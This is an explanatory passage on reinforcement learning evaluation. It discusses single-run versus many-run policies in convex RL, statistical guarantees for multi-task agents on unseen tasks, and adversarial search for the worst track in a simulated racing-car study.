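There is always a deterministic policy that is best for a single run, but it may have to remember what has happened so far. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent has six steps to spread its time evenly over three states. An agent with memory did this in every run. The policy that was best in the limit of infinitely many runs had no memory and acted at random, so some of its runs were uneven. The 2023 paper proves that finding the best single-run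 policy is NP-hard. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) introduces a method that instead searches for good actions during the run.

The 2022 paper suggested that the mismatch would fade in endless runs. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, show that it generally doesn't fade with discounting, where later steps count for less. With a discount factor of γ = 0.8, the first five steps have 67% of the total weight, so a bad start matters however long the run continues. Without discounting, luck averages out if every policy eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. It may not average out if a run can get stuck in one of several places, as with a sprinkler that ends up watering one field permanently.

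### Tasks the agent has never seen

A test on ten tasks doesn't directly tell the engineer how the agent will do on an eleventh. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, give a guarantee for new tasks that come from the same source as the test tasks. The procedure is:

1. Fix the policy and a pass mark B.
2. Draw n tasks independently from the source, and run the policy m times on each.
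3. For each task, compute a lower bound on the policy's expected performance that has at most a probability β of being too high.
4. Count the bounds that fall below B, and solve an equation for ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the sampled tasks and runs, the policy's expected performance is at least B on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the tasks from that source. The source can be any probability distribution, even an unknown one. The result doesn't depend on how the policy was trained or how complicated the environment is. But the test tasks have to be fresh, because a policy may do unusually well on tasks used to train or select it.

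For simplicity, we assume that we know each task's expected performance exactly. If more than a share ε of all tasks fail, the chance that n random tasks all pass is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. With n = 50 and ε = 8.8%, this bound is 1%. So if all 50 pass, we can say with 99% confidence that at least 91% of all tasks do.

In practice, some of the 50 lower bounds may be wrong. With β = 0.0001, the chance of at least one error is about 0.5%. The equation can allow for any number of errors from 0 to 50, so the theorem divides δ = 1% among these 51 possibilities, or about 0.02% each. Since 0.5% is more than 0.02%, the calculation has to allow for one wrong bound, which lowers the guaranteed share from 91% to 80%.

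The table gives the strongest guarantees available at 99% confidence, for the sample sizes in the paper, if the agent succeeds in every single test run:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Guaranteed share of tasks | Guaranteed success rate on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 80% | 91% |
| 100 | 300 | 30,000 | 88% | 97% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 93% | 99% |

The proof has a small gap when some tasks miss the pass mark. It drops those tasks and assumes that each remaining bound still has at most a probability β of being wrong. This assumption doesn't hold for a task that truly fails, because such a task remains only if its bound is wrong. Allowing for errors in all n bounds, not just the remaining ones, fixes the proof and barely changes the numbers.

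Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method on a grid world with slippery bridges, two simulated walking robots whose mass and size varied, and a robot that had to visit and avoid coloured zones. They compared the guarantees with estimates from 10 million runs per environment. The guaranteed shares were always below the estimated ones, as they should be, and often close to them.

The guarantee covers average performance within a task, so an agent can meet a 91% pass mark and still fail nearly one run in ten. Someone who needs a guarantee for the next run, as in a medical decision, has to draw a new task for every test run, because repeated runs on the same task are not independent evidence about the next task.

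Even in the best row of the table, the agent might always fail on up to 7% of tasks. More sampling reduces this share but never brings it to zero. Even if we knew the agent's exact performance on each sampled task, reducing the share to 0.1% would take 4,603 tasks, and the agent would have to pass them all. Supporting a claim about every possible task requires either listing and testing them all or proving the claim from their structure.

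The guarantee also depends on the mix of tasks staying the same. If the failing 7% become common after deployment, the agent could do far worse than guaranteed. A true worst-task score over a complete list of tasks holds for any mix of them. Schnitzer and colleagues leave changes in the mix, such as the move from simulation to the real world, to future work.

### Searching for the worst task

Some families of tasks are too large to list but have a structure that an adversary can exploit. *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization* (Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) trains a small simulated racing car for tracks made from five kinds of segment: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right. A track of 25 segments can take 5²⁵ (about 300 quadrillion) forms. Training a separate policy for each kind of segment isn't enough, because the car may finish one segment facing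 a wall and be unable to complete the next.

Their method trains the five policies against an adversary that picks the next segment whenever the car finishes one. The car's position at the end of a segment is worth only as much as it would be if the hardest next segment followed:

value at the end of a segment = min over the next segment of the value at its start.

The adversary therefore compares five options at a time instead of 300 quadrillion tracks. It can also respond to how the car left the last segment, which a fixed track can't do. So the car's score against the best such adversary is a lower bound on its score on the worst track. With a finite number of states and exact values, this gives a guarantee for every possible track without sampling. The racing car's neural networks only estimate the values, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the car.

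Jothimurugan and colleagues instead tested the trained policies against two opponents. One picked track segments at random, and the other searched for a track that the car couldn't finish. The second used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences and explores the most promising ones further. They ran the same tests on a robot that had to pass through up to five rooms, each with three exits. Their policies did better against both opponents than the four alternatives, which included a version of PAIRED.

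The two opponents gave similar results. Jothimurugan and colleagues explain that with so few kinds of subtask, random choices often produce a difficult sequence, such as a right exit after a left one. This is plausible, since about 41% of random five-room routes contain that pair, and about 64% of random 25-segment tracks contain a left turn followed directly by a right one. But the results would also be similar if both opponents had missed a rarer weakness in the car. If it failed only after one particular series of eight segments, about one random track in 22,000 would reveal the problem.

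When a search finds a failure, that is strong evidence of a real weakness once someone has repeated the run to check that it wasn't bad luck. The check is needed because picking the lowest of many noisy scores tends to pick out unlucky runs. Finding no failure is much weaker evidence that the agent has none, because the worst track's true score may be far below that of any track the search tried.

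Random testing lets us put a limit on how common failures are. If the car passes 300 random tracks, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of tracks, though 1% of this family is still 3 quadrillion tracks. This calculation doesn't apply to tree search, which doesn't sample at random. We could test the search by giving the car a known weakness, such as a failure after one rare series of turns, and measuring how often the search finds it.

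The adversary also can't choose tasks outside the family. Jothimurugan and colleagues note that the user has to supply a fixed set of subtasks, so searching these five segments won't show what the car does on a hill.
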